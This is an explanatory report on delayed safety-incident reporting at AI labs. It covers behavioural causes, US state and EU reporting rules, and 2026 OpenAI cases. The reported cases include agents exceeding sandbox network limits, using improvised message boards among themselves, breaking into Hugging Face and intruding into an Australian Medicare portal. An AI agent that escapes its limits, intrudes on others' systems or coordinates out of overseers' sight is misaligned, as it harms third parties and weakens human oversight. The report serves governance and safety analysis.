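# Why safety incidents inside AI labs are reported late, and which remedies fit which cause

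## What is a delayed incident report, and what can cause one?

A delayed incident report is one that reaches the people who can act on it days or weeks after at least one colleague knew about the incident. Companies that build advanced AI systems test them before and after release, and sometimes a system under test does something the company meant to prevent. The person who sees it happen is usually a researcher or an engineer, while the people who can stop the test, fix the vulnerability or warn an outsider often work elsewhere in the company.

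In a hypothetical case, an AI lab leaves a coding agent (a language model that runs commands and edits files by itself) working over a weekend in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The agent should be able to reach only one internal server, which holds software packages. On Friday night it fetches a page from a public website. On Monday morning a researcher reading the logs to find out why a task failed notices the web address, thinks it odd, and goes back to her failed task. The company's security lead first hears about it three weeks later. As far as anybody can tell, it caused no harm, but the same sandbox setup has run a few hundred more times by then.

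### From the event to the outside world

The report itself is one moment in a longer chain:

1. Event. The agent reaches the website.
2. Noticing. A person sees some sign of it, here a line in a log.
3. Recognition. She sees that it belongs to the kind of event that staff must report, and is more than an ordinary oddity of a test run.
4. Knowing the duty and the route. She knows that reporting it falls to her, and where to send the report.
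5. Willingness. She wants to send it more than she wants to avoid whatever may follow.
6. Opportunity. She has the time and a working channel, and someone is at the other end of it.
7. Internal report. She tells the person or team responsible for incidents inside the company.
8. Triage. That team works out whether the event is real and how serious it is.
9. Escalation. The team passes the report up to someone with the authority to stop work or order a response.
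10. External notification. The company tells a regulator, an affected organisation or the public.

Real cases are less orderly than this. A manager may halt a test before anyone has done any triage, and a busy person may not realize she is unwilling to report until she opens the form. Still, a failure at an early step usually deprives the later steps of what they need. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on a larger scale when they applied a set of criteria for international escalation to ten AI incidents. Where data or definitions were missing, the later triggers could not be applied.

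In this report, a safety incident is an event in which an AI system, or the way people test or run it, causes harm or breaks a safety limit. The website visit counts because the agent broke a limit on network access. If a firewall had stopped the request, the event would have been a near miss, one that could have caused harm but did not. Many official definitions are narrower. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared them and found that most policy-oriented ones, including the European Union's, require harm to have already happened. A researcher who relied on such a definition would have some excuse for how she handled the visit on Monday morning.

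### The detection gap and the reporting gap

The delay before the security lead hears has two parts. The detection gap is the time from an event until any staff member notices it, here the weekend between the agent's request and the researcher's glance at the log. The reporting gap is the time from then until the responsible people hear of it, here the next three weeks.

Nobody withheld anything over the weekend, because nobody knew. A detection gap like this is an engineering problem, and a company can shorten it with better logs, automated monitors and people on a rota to read the alerts. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the controls of a generic AI lab from public documents and questioned, among other things, whether a 30-minute lag in monitoring is short enough for agents that act fast. Once the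 researcher has seen the line in the log, any further delay depends on what she understands, what she wants and what she is allowed to do at work. Only this second gap is about staff conduct. It starts when she notices the line, so it includes any time she loses by not understanding what she saw.

When a monitor alerts the security team directly, there is almost no reporting gap. But Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which humans, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were production incidents in a commercial service, so the share for safety incidents inside a lab could be quite different.

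Paperwork can make it hard to tell the two gaps apart. The European Commission's draft template for serious incidents has fields for a start date, an end date and a date of detection, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that it doesn't formally define them. In the invented case, the company could enter the Monday when the researcher saw the log, or the day three weeks later when the security lead learned of it. The later date would make a reporting gap look like a detection gap, and a regulator reading the form would have no reason to suspect that anyone had known earlier. Hospital research can also combine the two gaps. Hewitt, Chreim and Forster (2016), in *Incident reporting systems*, follow a report from detection through analysis to learning, but their "detection" stage includes both spotting an event and filing the report.

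### Internal reports and whistleblowing

Whistleblowing means a staff member reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act, often outside the normal chain of command. People confuse it with an internal report partly because the same employee could make either with the same facts, and partly because the literature doesn't use the term consistently. *The Sound of Silence*, from the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada, uses Near and Miceli's 1985 definition, the disclosure of "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices" to anyone who may be able to do something about them, and then treats "whistleblowing" and "speaking up" as equivalents. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* gives Near and Miceli's definition alongside a much narrower one, in which the whistleblower releases non-public information outside the normal channels as a moral protest. The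 Vance Center's *Review of International Standards for Whistleblower Protection* (2024) includes both internal and external channels, and public disclosure can count as well.

The other terms also vary in meaning between papers. Sidhu and colleagues mostly use "reporting" to mean what a company sends to an authority, which is external notification in the chain above. Gomez and colleagues use "escalation" to mean calling for international coordination, rather than a security lead phoning a vice-president.

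The researcher with the odd web address is not a whistleblower under either definition, because she has only a hole in a sandbox to disclose, not an illegitimate practice. She would become one if she told the security lead, he covered it up, and she went to a regulator.

Confusing an incident report with an allegation of noncompliance can itself delay the report. One AI developer's safety framework directs employees who suspect a violation of the framework to a "Raising Concerns Policy". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the company at 25% for speak-up culture because the policy guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. A researcher who thought such a policy was the place to report a stray web request would find a procedure for alleging noncompliance, and she might well decide that the request was too minor for it.

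### Three families of cause

The steps between noticing an incident and reporting it can fail in three broad ways. Staff may not understand what they have seen or what they must do about it. They may understand but hold back because of fear, loyalty or futility (the belief that a report will change nothing). Or they may be ready to report, but the organisation has not given them the time, a usable route or an owner to report to.

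The division comes from COM-B, a model of behaviour that Michie, van Stralen and West (2011) developed in *The behaviour change wheel* with health care and public health in mind. In it, a behaviour (the B) needs capability, opportunity and motivation. Capability is a person's psychological and physical capacity for the activity, including knowledge and skills. Opportunity is everything outside the person that makes the behaviour possible or prompts it. Motivation includes habit and emotion as well as deliberate choice. The model draws on a 1991 meeting of behavioural theorists in the United States, who agreed that a deliberate act requires the skill, a strong intention and no environmental constraint that rules it out. It also draws on the old principle of American criminal law that a prosecutor must show means, opportunity and motive.

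Each component has two forms. Capability can be physical or psychological, and opportunity can be physical (time, tools) or social (what the surrounding culture makes thinkable). Motivation can be reflective, as in plans and evaluations, or automatic, as in impulses and feelings. *Ethical preparedness in health research and care* adds that a person must be more motivated to do the thing than to do other things, which matters for busy people. The researcher on Monday morning, for example, has a failed task open in front of her, and fixing it can compete with reporting the incident.

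Michie and colleagues illustrate what the model adds with a study of family doctors. The study had found that worry about harming the relationship with the patient accounted for significant variation in how often doctors advised smokers to quit, which suggests a remedy aimed at the worry. Michie and colleagues looked at what the behaviour requires. The doctors knew how to give the advice and broadly approved of giving it, but they had little time, few cues to prompt them and no emotional reward for doing it. A shortage of time that affects every doctor equally will not show up as a difference between doctors, but it may still be what stops them. Similarly, a survey of AI researchers who are all equally short of time could miss that shortage as a cause of late reporting.

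Michie and colleagues tested whether two coders would sort the parts of existing public-health programmes into the same types of intervention. Agreement was 88% for an English tobacco strategy and 79% for guidance on obesity. This is evidence about sorting remedies, and it does not establish that two investigators would find the same cause for a given failure to report. COM-B's categories can also overlap. A team in which nobody ever reports anything lacks social opportunity in the model's terms, but a new member may experience this as fear.

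### The same three weeks, three ways

Suppose that the researcher never thinks of the web request as an incident. Agents do strange things in tests all day, nothing broke, and she thinks an incident needs a victim. She would have told the security lead on Monday if he had asked. Hospital staff reason like this about near misses. "I think people are thinking it's not an incident, it's a near miss," one interviewee told Hewitt and colleagues, in a division where staff were officially told to report near misses too. Other sectors try to prevent this through their definitions of an incident. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) gives the example of the NTSB, the American transport-accident investigator, whose criteria for a reportable incident include some malfunctions that harm nobody. Capability also requires knowing what the rules say to do about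 an incident. The researcher might recognize the incident but believe that she only had to correct the sandbox's settings herself.

Someone who fully understands the rules may still delay a report because she wrote the settings involved and her performance review is a month away, because a friend wrote them, or because she reported something similar in the spring and never heard back. Doctors in Hewitt and colleagues' interviews were still wary of punishment by a superior and of souring relations with a colleague, even though their hospital's reporting system was officially non-punitive. Archer, Hull and colleagues (2017), in *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting*, reviewed 110 studies from many kinds of health care setting and found fear of blame, reluctance to report peers, and the perception that reports bring no improvement. According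 to *Incident and Adverse-Event Reporting in Undergraduate Dental Education*, dental students feared causing trouble and suspected that nobody would listen.

A report can also be delayed when the person who notices an incident tries to report it promptly. She might write to the security channel at ten on Monday, but if the engineer who used to read it has changed teams, the reporting gap continues until someone else sees the message. Or she might open a form with a compulsory severity rating she can't work out, save a draft, and lose track of it during a busy week. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* reports that 52 staff in focus groups at one English mental-health trust named time as the biggest barrier to reporting. They added that reporting at once is not always possible after a serious event, when patients and colleagues need attention first.

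Ownership is the part of this with some evidence about AI companies, though it is indirect. Carlucci and colleagues found four control actions in the public documents with no named person or body to carry them out, including incident reporting and the authority to pause or restrict a system. They note that the companies may have internal owners they have not disclosed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists ambiguous decision authority among the sources of risk, but leaves out recording and reporting to keep the review's scope manageable.

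Most of the evidence on staff conduct comes from health care, so applying it to an AI lab needs justification. The two settings are fairly similar, since hospitals and labs both employ skilled people who work in teams under time pressure, and both need reports of events that often hurt nobody. But incidents should be harder to recognise in a lab than on a ward, because an agent's misbehaviour may have no precedent. In one of the hospital divisions that Hewitt and colleagues studied, falls and medication errors made up the vast majority of reports, and nurses can easily recognise a fall. Fear of being sued by a patient, on the other hand, has no close counterpart for a researcher reading logs.

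### Why the cause matters

In all three versions, the security lead sees the same three weeks with nothing in the inbox. Asking staff afterwards may not reveal which cause was responsible. *Practice, perceived barriers and motivating factors to medical-incident reporting* surveyed 158 staff at a Ugandan hospital and found that majorities cited all three kinds of cause, with 52.5% pointing to lack of knowledge about incidents, 53.8% to the absence of an incident team and 65.2% to punishment by the administration. The barriers that people named had no significant association with reporting. One cause can also strengthen another. A vague rule makes it easier for a frightened person to tell herself that nothing reportable happened, and people who never get a reply to their reports come to believe that reporting is futile, even if they didn't think so at first.

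A remedy for the wrong cause may not shorten the delay. Training, for example, will not help a researcher who already knows she should report an incident but is afraid to. *Effects on incident reporting after educating residents in patient safety*, a controlled study of hospital doctors in training, found that the number of reports they made in the hospital's own system stayed low after a patient safety course. Their attitudes and intentions towards reporting were mainly positive, and they filled in many incident cards during the course, so they had plenty to report. The study attributes the low number to the norms around the doctors and how able they felt to act, but this is conjecture, because its researchers did not systematically identify the barriers to reporting.

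Legal protection, by contrast, doesn't help when a researcher dismissed a log line as a harmless oddity. She isn't afraid of retaliation, so a law against it gives her no reason to look at the line again. Neither measure helps if she wrote to the security channel on the Monday and nobody was reading it.

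## What must staff at AI companies report, to whom and by when?

Very little in AI law requires an individual employee to report anything. The laws on safety incidents at AI developers require the company to tell a government body within a set time. Whether the researcher with the odd web address has to tell the security lead depends on her employer's rules. But a company can report only what it knows, so its legal duty depends partly on what employees tell it.

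Three American state laws (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, set the main rules for the most advanced models.

### What is in force in December 2026

SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of its full text. The RAISE Act's reporting duty starts on January 1, 2027, according to New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same start date for SB 315, which the governor signed in July. Illinois companies have until 2028 to publish a safety framework and arrange audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial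 Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed bill, sets no such delay for incident reports. That version predates the signing, but Illinois Senate Democrats later gave the same deadlines and recipients for these reports.

The European code is voluntary. A company can sign it to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act, or show this another way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), those duties apply from August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from August 2026.

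No US federal statute overrides the state laws, but *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported at the end of November that one could be passed. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would bar new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. One of its two sponsors now wants stricter state laws to survive. More states may act in the meantime. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that a Utah lawmaker plans to reintroduce a bill that would make AI companies report incidents.

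| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 | Starts January 1, 2027 | Voluntary; underlying EU duties in force |
| Reportable event | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident involving the company's model |
| Who owes the report | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Company that signed the code |
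| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and Attorney General | European AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What starts the clock | "Discovering" the incident | Determining that one occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
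| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |

A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The three state laws have similar definitions but quite different deadlines, so Davis Wright Tremaine's description of them as substantially harmonised and a de facto national standard is fair only for the definitions. From January, a company covered by all three will have three days to send a report that California alone would let it send after two weeks.

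### What counts as an incident

The three states define a critical safety incident in almost the same words. It is any one of these:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), changes them or copies them out without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
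- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a high threshold for "catastrophic" risk. The risk must be that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars of property damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

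In the hypothetical case, an agent in a test reaches the internet when it shouldn't, and nobody is harmed. This event is not reportable under the state definition. Nobody touches the weights, and no catastrophe follows. The agent may briefly escape its developer's control, but loss of control counts only when somebody dies or is injured. The only other ground for reporting is deception, and an agent that fetches a page through a badly configured network has not deceived anyone.

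The case would be harder if the network had a working filter and the agent got past it by disguising its request as a call to the package server. That looks like a deceptive technique against a control, and the exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception wouldn't obviously apply, because the agent was doing an ordinary coding test. Somebody would still have to judge whether the trick demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The researcher is badly placed to do that with one line of a log. She would need to know what else the model could have done with an open connection, and perhaps whether it had done the same in other runs.

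The original event isn't reportable under the European code either. In Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the part of the code on the most advanced models, the deadline depends on what the model's involvement led to:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
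- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations

A visit to a public web page leads to none of these. If the agent had broken into another company's servers, though, the code would probably require a report within five days, because it counts cyberattacks as cybersecurity breaches. The state laws probably would not require a report unless the break-in caused harm on a catastrophic scale or the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that met the deception test.

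The code requires a company's full report on a serious incident to include any patterns from its monitoring that the company can reasonably connect to the incident, and these may include data on near misses. So the AI Office might learn of the web request if a serious incident followed and somebody had recorded the request at the time.

A researcher could correctly conclude that none of the four texts required a report, but others at the company may still need to know about the event. The security lead has reasons to fix the sandbox whether or not the event meets a statutory definition, and he may be the only person with enough information to see that it does. If a company trained its staff on the legal definition alone, they would learn not to report most of what its security team wants to know.

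California's law defines "critical safety incident" in two different ways. Under the definition that governs companies' reports, a theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The part on employees' rights also counts a theft that results in property damage, and its definition extends to models below the computing threshold. An employee who reads a notice about her rights could therefore think her employer must report incidents that it doesn't have to report.

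### When does a company know?

All four texts count the deadline from when the company reaches a certain state of knowledge. California's runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and the European one from when signatories "become aware of the involvement of their model". Neither phrase settles whether the deadline starts to run when a junior researcher knows but management does not.

Suppose the log had shown something plainly reportable and the timing was the same, so the researcher sees it on a Monday and the security lead hears of it 21 days later. If the researcher's knowledge counts as the company's, New York's 72-hour deadline passes that Thursday and California's 15-day deadline passes before the security lead hears anything, which puts the company in breach in both states. If only the security lead's knowledge counts, the company could report to New York as late as day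 24 and to California as late as day 36 and still comply.

There are decent arguments for both readings. American courts often treat what an employee learns on the job as known to her employer if it bears on her duties. An attorney general could argue that this covers what a researcher sees in test logs she is paid to read. The company could answer that she was reading them to find out why a task had failed, and that safety was someone else's job. It could add that nobody "discovers" a critical safety incident by looking at a log line without understanding it. The company's answer is stronger in California, where "discovering" an incident might mean discovering the event or discovering that the event qualifies.

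New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 rule out part of that argument. The reporting period starts when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred, even if nobody has yet formed that belief. If managers have the facts and spend two weeks debating how to classify them, the deadline passes during the debate. But the developer must still learn the facts. Both laws define a developer as a "person" and define "person" to include a corporation, but the definitions don't specify whose knowledge inside the corporation counts.

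The European wording adds a different uncertainty, because the reporting period starts only once a company knows that its model was involved in an incident. The company may have learned of the incident itself earlier, say from a newspaper. The code reduces this delay somewhat by requiring a report when the company suspects a causal link with reasonable likelihood, even without proof.

According to one of the code's recitals, the relevant details are often scattered and may have been lost or overwritten by the time a company becomes aware of a serious incident. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, concludes that companies need to track and document such information beforehand. The code commits signatories to keeping records and retaining them for at least five years. These records could help an investigator reconstruct a delay, but they don't determine when the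 company became aware.

The two readings also create different incentives. If a researcher's knowledge counts, a slow internal report can lead to a fine, so the company has a reason to build a fast route from the people who read logs to the people who file reports. If only senior people's knowledge counts, the company faces no legal penalty for that delay. It might even prefer that senior people not hear too early, although nothing in these texts shows that any company thinks this way.

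Regulators may not find out how long a report took to move through a company. The three states require their reporting forms to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it arose from internal use of a model, but not the date an employee first noticed it. The code requires the start and end dates of the incident and the chain of events leading to it, but also has no specific entry for when an employee first noticed it. California must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, beginning in January 2027, but the summary cannot show these internal delays unless the state collects more than the minimum information.

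### What the laws give employees

None of the four texts penalises an employee for failing to speak up. In the three states, the penalties apply to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one in New York and Illinois. Smaller frontier developers must file the same reports but don't face these penalties.

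The laws mainly permit employees to report, rather than require it. SB 53 and SB 315 protect certain disclosures by a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Covered employees may tell the authorities, their manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The researcher who was debugging a failed task may not be covered, although California's and Illinois's general whistleblower laws still apply to her.

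Large developers must also give covered employees an internal process for making anonymous disclosures. Anyone who uses it must get a monthly update on what the company has done in response, and officers and directors must see the disclosures at least quarterly, except any officer or director accused in the disclosure. The process doesn't cover the researcher's stray web request, because the employee must believe in good faith that the company's activities present a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law.

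Both laws require the company to notify covered employees of their "rights and responsibilities" under the section. The section doesn't create a duty for employees to report, though the word "responsibilities" could suggest one. Employees would have to look for any such duty in the company's own policies.

She could also report to the state herself, though that would be an unusual way to get a sandbox fixed. All three states must set up a reporting mechanism that both developers and the public can use. The authorities must review reports from developers but are not required to review those from the public.

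### What company policies add

SB 53 gives company policies some legal force. A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and it can be fined for failing to follow the framework. If a company promises in its framework that staff will report every sandbox failure within a day, and one goes unreported for three weeks, the company could be in breach. But the only incidents the framework must cover are critical safety incidents, so a company can leave out lesser ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation.

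That evaluation scored the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk governance, which includes risk culture, was 20%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, so most of the missing commitments are ones that some AI company has already made. The researchers suggest that this figure is high because AI companies can copy established governance practices from other industries.

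A researcher with something to report needs a person with clear responsibility for risk, and the scores show that few frameworks name one. Anthropic scored 75% for documenting in detail a position similar to an executive risk officer. Microsoft, G42 and Cohere scored 25% each for mentioning a related role. The evaluation mentions no such role at the other eight, which include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Frameworks also often leave unclear who makes the final decision on significant steps such as pausing development, so an employee may not know who would act on her report. Phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" allow companies to take no such steps.

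OpenAI's framework refers employees who suspect a violation to the company's published Raising Concerns Policy, which prohibits retaliation and offers an anonymous hotline. Neither protection specifies what an employee should do about an unexplained event that may have broken no rule.

The evaluation's scores are better evidence of what outsiders can hold a company to than of what its staff know. The evaluation checked whether documents contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was, and its researchers acknowledge that a company's practice may differ from what it writes down. An engineer at Meta or Google DeepMind may have an internal handbook that lists an incident channel and a telephone number, but the handbook would not have changed the company's score. The scores also date from 2025, before SB 53's requirement for an anonymous channel applied and before OpenAI issued its disclosure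 framework in September 2026.

The European code says more about how a company should be organised internally than the state laws do. Signatories commit to defining who manages the response to serious incidents. The code suggests executives such as the head of research, with operational managers taking on narrower responsibilities. To meet the commitment in the way the code lays out, a company must also make an executive who doesn't run research or product development responsible for monitoring risk. The security lead would then at least have somebody to call, but these commitments don't require the researcher to call the security lead.

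The code also lists signs of a healthy risk culture. One is that anonymous surveys show that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and are familiar with the company's framework. Another is that staff use internal reporting channels and the company acts on their reports. A third is that the company informs workers of its whistleblower policy every year and makes it readily available, for instance by publishing it. These are examples joined by "and/or", so a company can sign the code without running a survey or putting its policy on a website. Such a survey would be valuable because it would distinguish employees who don't know where to report from those who know but would rather not.

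## Where did the delays arise in the incidents of 2026?

The three incidents of 2026 with the fullest public record all involved agents that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was training or testing. The delay arose at a different stage each time. OpenAI staff had known for more than six weeks that agents were exceeding their limits when agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. An intrusion into an Australian health statistics portal went unnoticed for almost two months, and OpenAI then took at least four more weeks to tell the Australian government. OpenAI staff reportedly knew for weeks that other agents were using a German wiki as a message board before Reuters made it public.

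The dates show roughly where in the reporting chain each report stopped, and they rule out some explanations. They are much weaker evidence of what the people involved were thinking.

### Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report on the break-in, published in August, dates what its staff saw and did.

| Date | What people did | Step on the chain |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw instances of internet access that the rules did not allow | Noticing |
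| June 27 | After an automated alert, on-call staff traced the activity to a test of hacking skills, found that agents were using a message board, and advised that the test need not stop | Triage |
| July 5–6 | After an outage, responders found a serious compromise, took the affected service offline and added restrictions. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or what it meant | Triage, with incomplete escalation |
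| July 7 | Staff resumed the tests | |
| July 17 | A day after Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected | |
| July 19 | After another automated alert, responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later | Triage and containment |
| July 20 | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face | External notification |
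| July 21 | OpenAI told the public | External notification |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. OpenAI found the connection on July 20, nine days after the break-in began, and told Hugging Face the same day. Nearly all of the delay in reporting the break-in itself therefore came from OpenAI detecting it late.

The alert that led to containment came 54 days after the first sighting of the agents' earlier behaviour, around May 26. The reporting gap accounts for at most 32 of those days, because the on-call responders knew about the message board by June 27. The delay over the other 22 days lay in how the responders judged the problem and whom they told.

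In its report, OpenAI doesn't identify the team that saw the agents in May or say whether its members told anybody. If they told nobody, any of the three families of cause could explain their silence. They may have taken the internet access for one more oddity of a test run, been reluctant to interrupt a colleague's experiment, or not known whom to tell. If they did tell somebody, the delay arose later in the reporting chain. A detection gap can't be the whole explanation, because the team saw agents break a limit 46 days before the break-in began. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but people had a much earlier warning, and an earlier page helps only if the people who get it decide to act.

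On June 27 they decided not to. This is the most informative moment in the record because it clearly rules out several explanations for the delay. The responders were at work, received the alert, and investigated it. A monitoring tool had brought the matter to them, so nobody had to overcome a fear of reporting it. Their judgement was at fault, or possibly they lacked the authority to act on it.

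The responders may have misjudged the danger, though this is conjecture. The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security vulnerabilities, so a responder who saw agents probing a network could have concluded that the test was working. OpenAI said that stopping the run "was not required", which could mean that the responders saw no danger or that they knew of no rule that obliged them to stop it. They may also have been unwilling to halt other people's work. OpenAI now plans to clarify who may pause or terminate such activity, which suggests that some people did not know this in June.

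By July 5 the responders had known about the message board for eight days, so their leaders should have had this information too. But according to OpenAI, neither the board's existence nor the significance of the agents' communication was "apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Perhaps nobody told them about the board, or perhaps somebody mentioned it in a long technical summary and they didn't see why it mattered. Either way, this was a failure of escalation between the people who investigated incidents and the people in charge of them.

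The same responders, or their colleagues, reported a different part of the problem quickly. On July 6, a day after they found the compromise, OpenAI told JFrog, the software's maker, about the vulnerability the agents had used. Security teams have established routines for telling a vendor about a flaw in its product, but a group of agents passing notes to one another fit no obvious category, and there was no obvious person to tell. A failure to recognize the problem, or the lack of a route for reporting it, explains this contrast better than a general reluctance to pass on bad news. The contrast doesn't rule out reluctance, because telling another company about its bug is much easier than telling your own managers that their tests should stay off.

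OpenAI attributes the delay mainly to difficulty recognising the incident. The company argues in its report that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into existing categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising such behaviour can take experts from several teams. In September it said it had at first seen the incident mainly as a security issue, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. It later concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies", meaning ones their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks. OpenAI's explanation would account well for the response on July 5 and 6, when responders looked for vulnerabilities, closed the ones they found and let the tests resume without asking why the agents were behaving this way or whether they would do it again.

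It is also the least embarrassing explanation for the company, because it puts much of the blame on novelty. The report does concede that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Sabin (2026) writes more bluntly in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. For May 26 and June 27, "failed to act on" is more accurate than "missed."

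A better answer would need the May team's messages or the notes that the on-call staff made on June 27, but OpenAI has published neither. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report contains essentially no reasoning from any OpenAI employee. OpenAI invited outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research to examine the incident, but Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that it limited them to roughly the week of the break-in and a few days in its offices. They therefore would not have examined what the team did in May or why the responders let the test continue in June.

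### The Medicare portal

On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what people did next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament on November 23. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by August 12, and the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10.

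As far as is known, nobody noticed the intrusion for up to 54 days. For at least 29 days after that, OpenAI knew about it and Australia did not. The first period may have been shorter and the second longer, because somebody at OpenAI may have noticed the intrusion before the security team recorded it. The Hugging Face figure is also 54 days, by coincidence, but that period began when staff first saw the behaviour, whereas this one ended when staff found the intrusion.

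OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the intrusion, though press reports often say 84. The intrusion took place early on June 19 in Australia (June 18 in California), and the email arrived on September 10 in Australia (September 9 in California). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), for example, mixes the two time zones by counting from June 18 to September 10. The time difference may also explain why Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) dates OpenAI's discovery to August 11.

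OpenAI detected the Australian activity only when it looked for other organisations affected by its earlier training and testing. It began that review after the Hugging Face incident and found the activity in mid-August, according to the company's statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The review spanned billions of runs. If Hugging Face had not noticed and announced its own break-in, the Medicare intrusion might have stayed undetected for much longer.

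The later 29 days of delay arose in triage, escalation or external notification. The security team, which would have received an internal report, had the facts by August 12, so a researcher's confusion about an odd log line or fear of telling the security lead can't explain the wait after that.

OpenAI says that it had meant to finish investigating before it sent the agencies a full account, and that it should have told them earlier what it had found so far. Bot Mutiny relays this from OpenAI's apology of September 28, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The wait is hard to defend because the account Australia got after at least 29 days was incomplete, and OpenAI had to correct it on a point any security team would want to know about. In its email, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, the statement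 that IT-Online relays listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

The error suggests that the investigation was still going on, and it was a large one. OpenAI found activity affecting four Australian agencies, and by September 25 it had notified dozens of third parties around the world on a rolling basis, according to MeriTalk. A small team with a long queue that usually finished each case before telling anyone would be late even if nobody wanted to hide anything. The record is therefore consistent with a shortage of time and with the lack of a rule on when to notify.

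The delay over the Medicare intrusion is also consistent with reluctance. In July, OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it found the link, so it was able to notify a victim before it had finished investigating. But Hugging Face had already gone public by then, and the two companies were in contact. In August, only OpenAI knew about the Medicare intrusion, and it was already dealing with publicity over the first incident. This doesn't prove that anyone chose to wait for a quieter moment, but the published dates don't rule it out.

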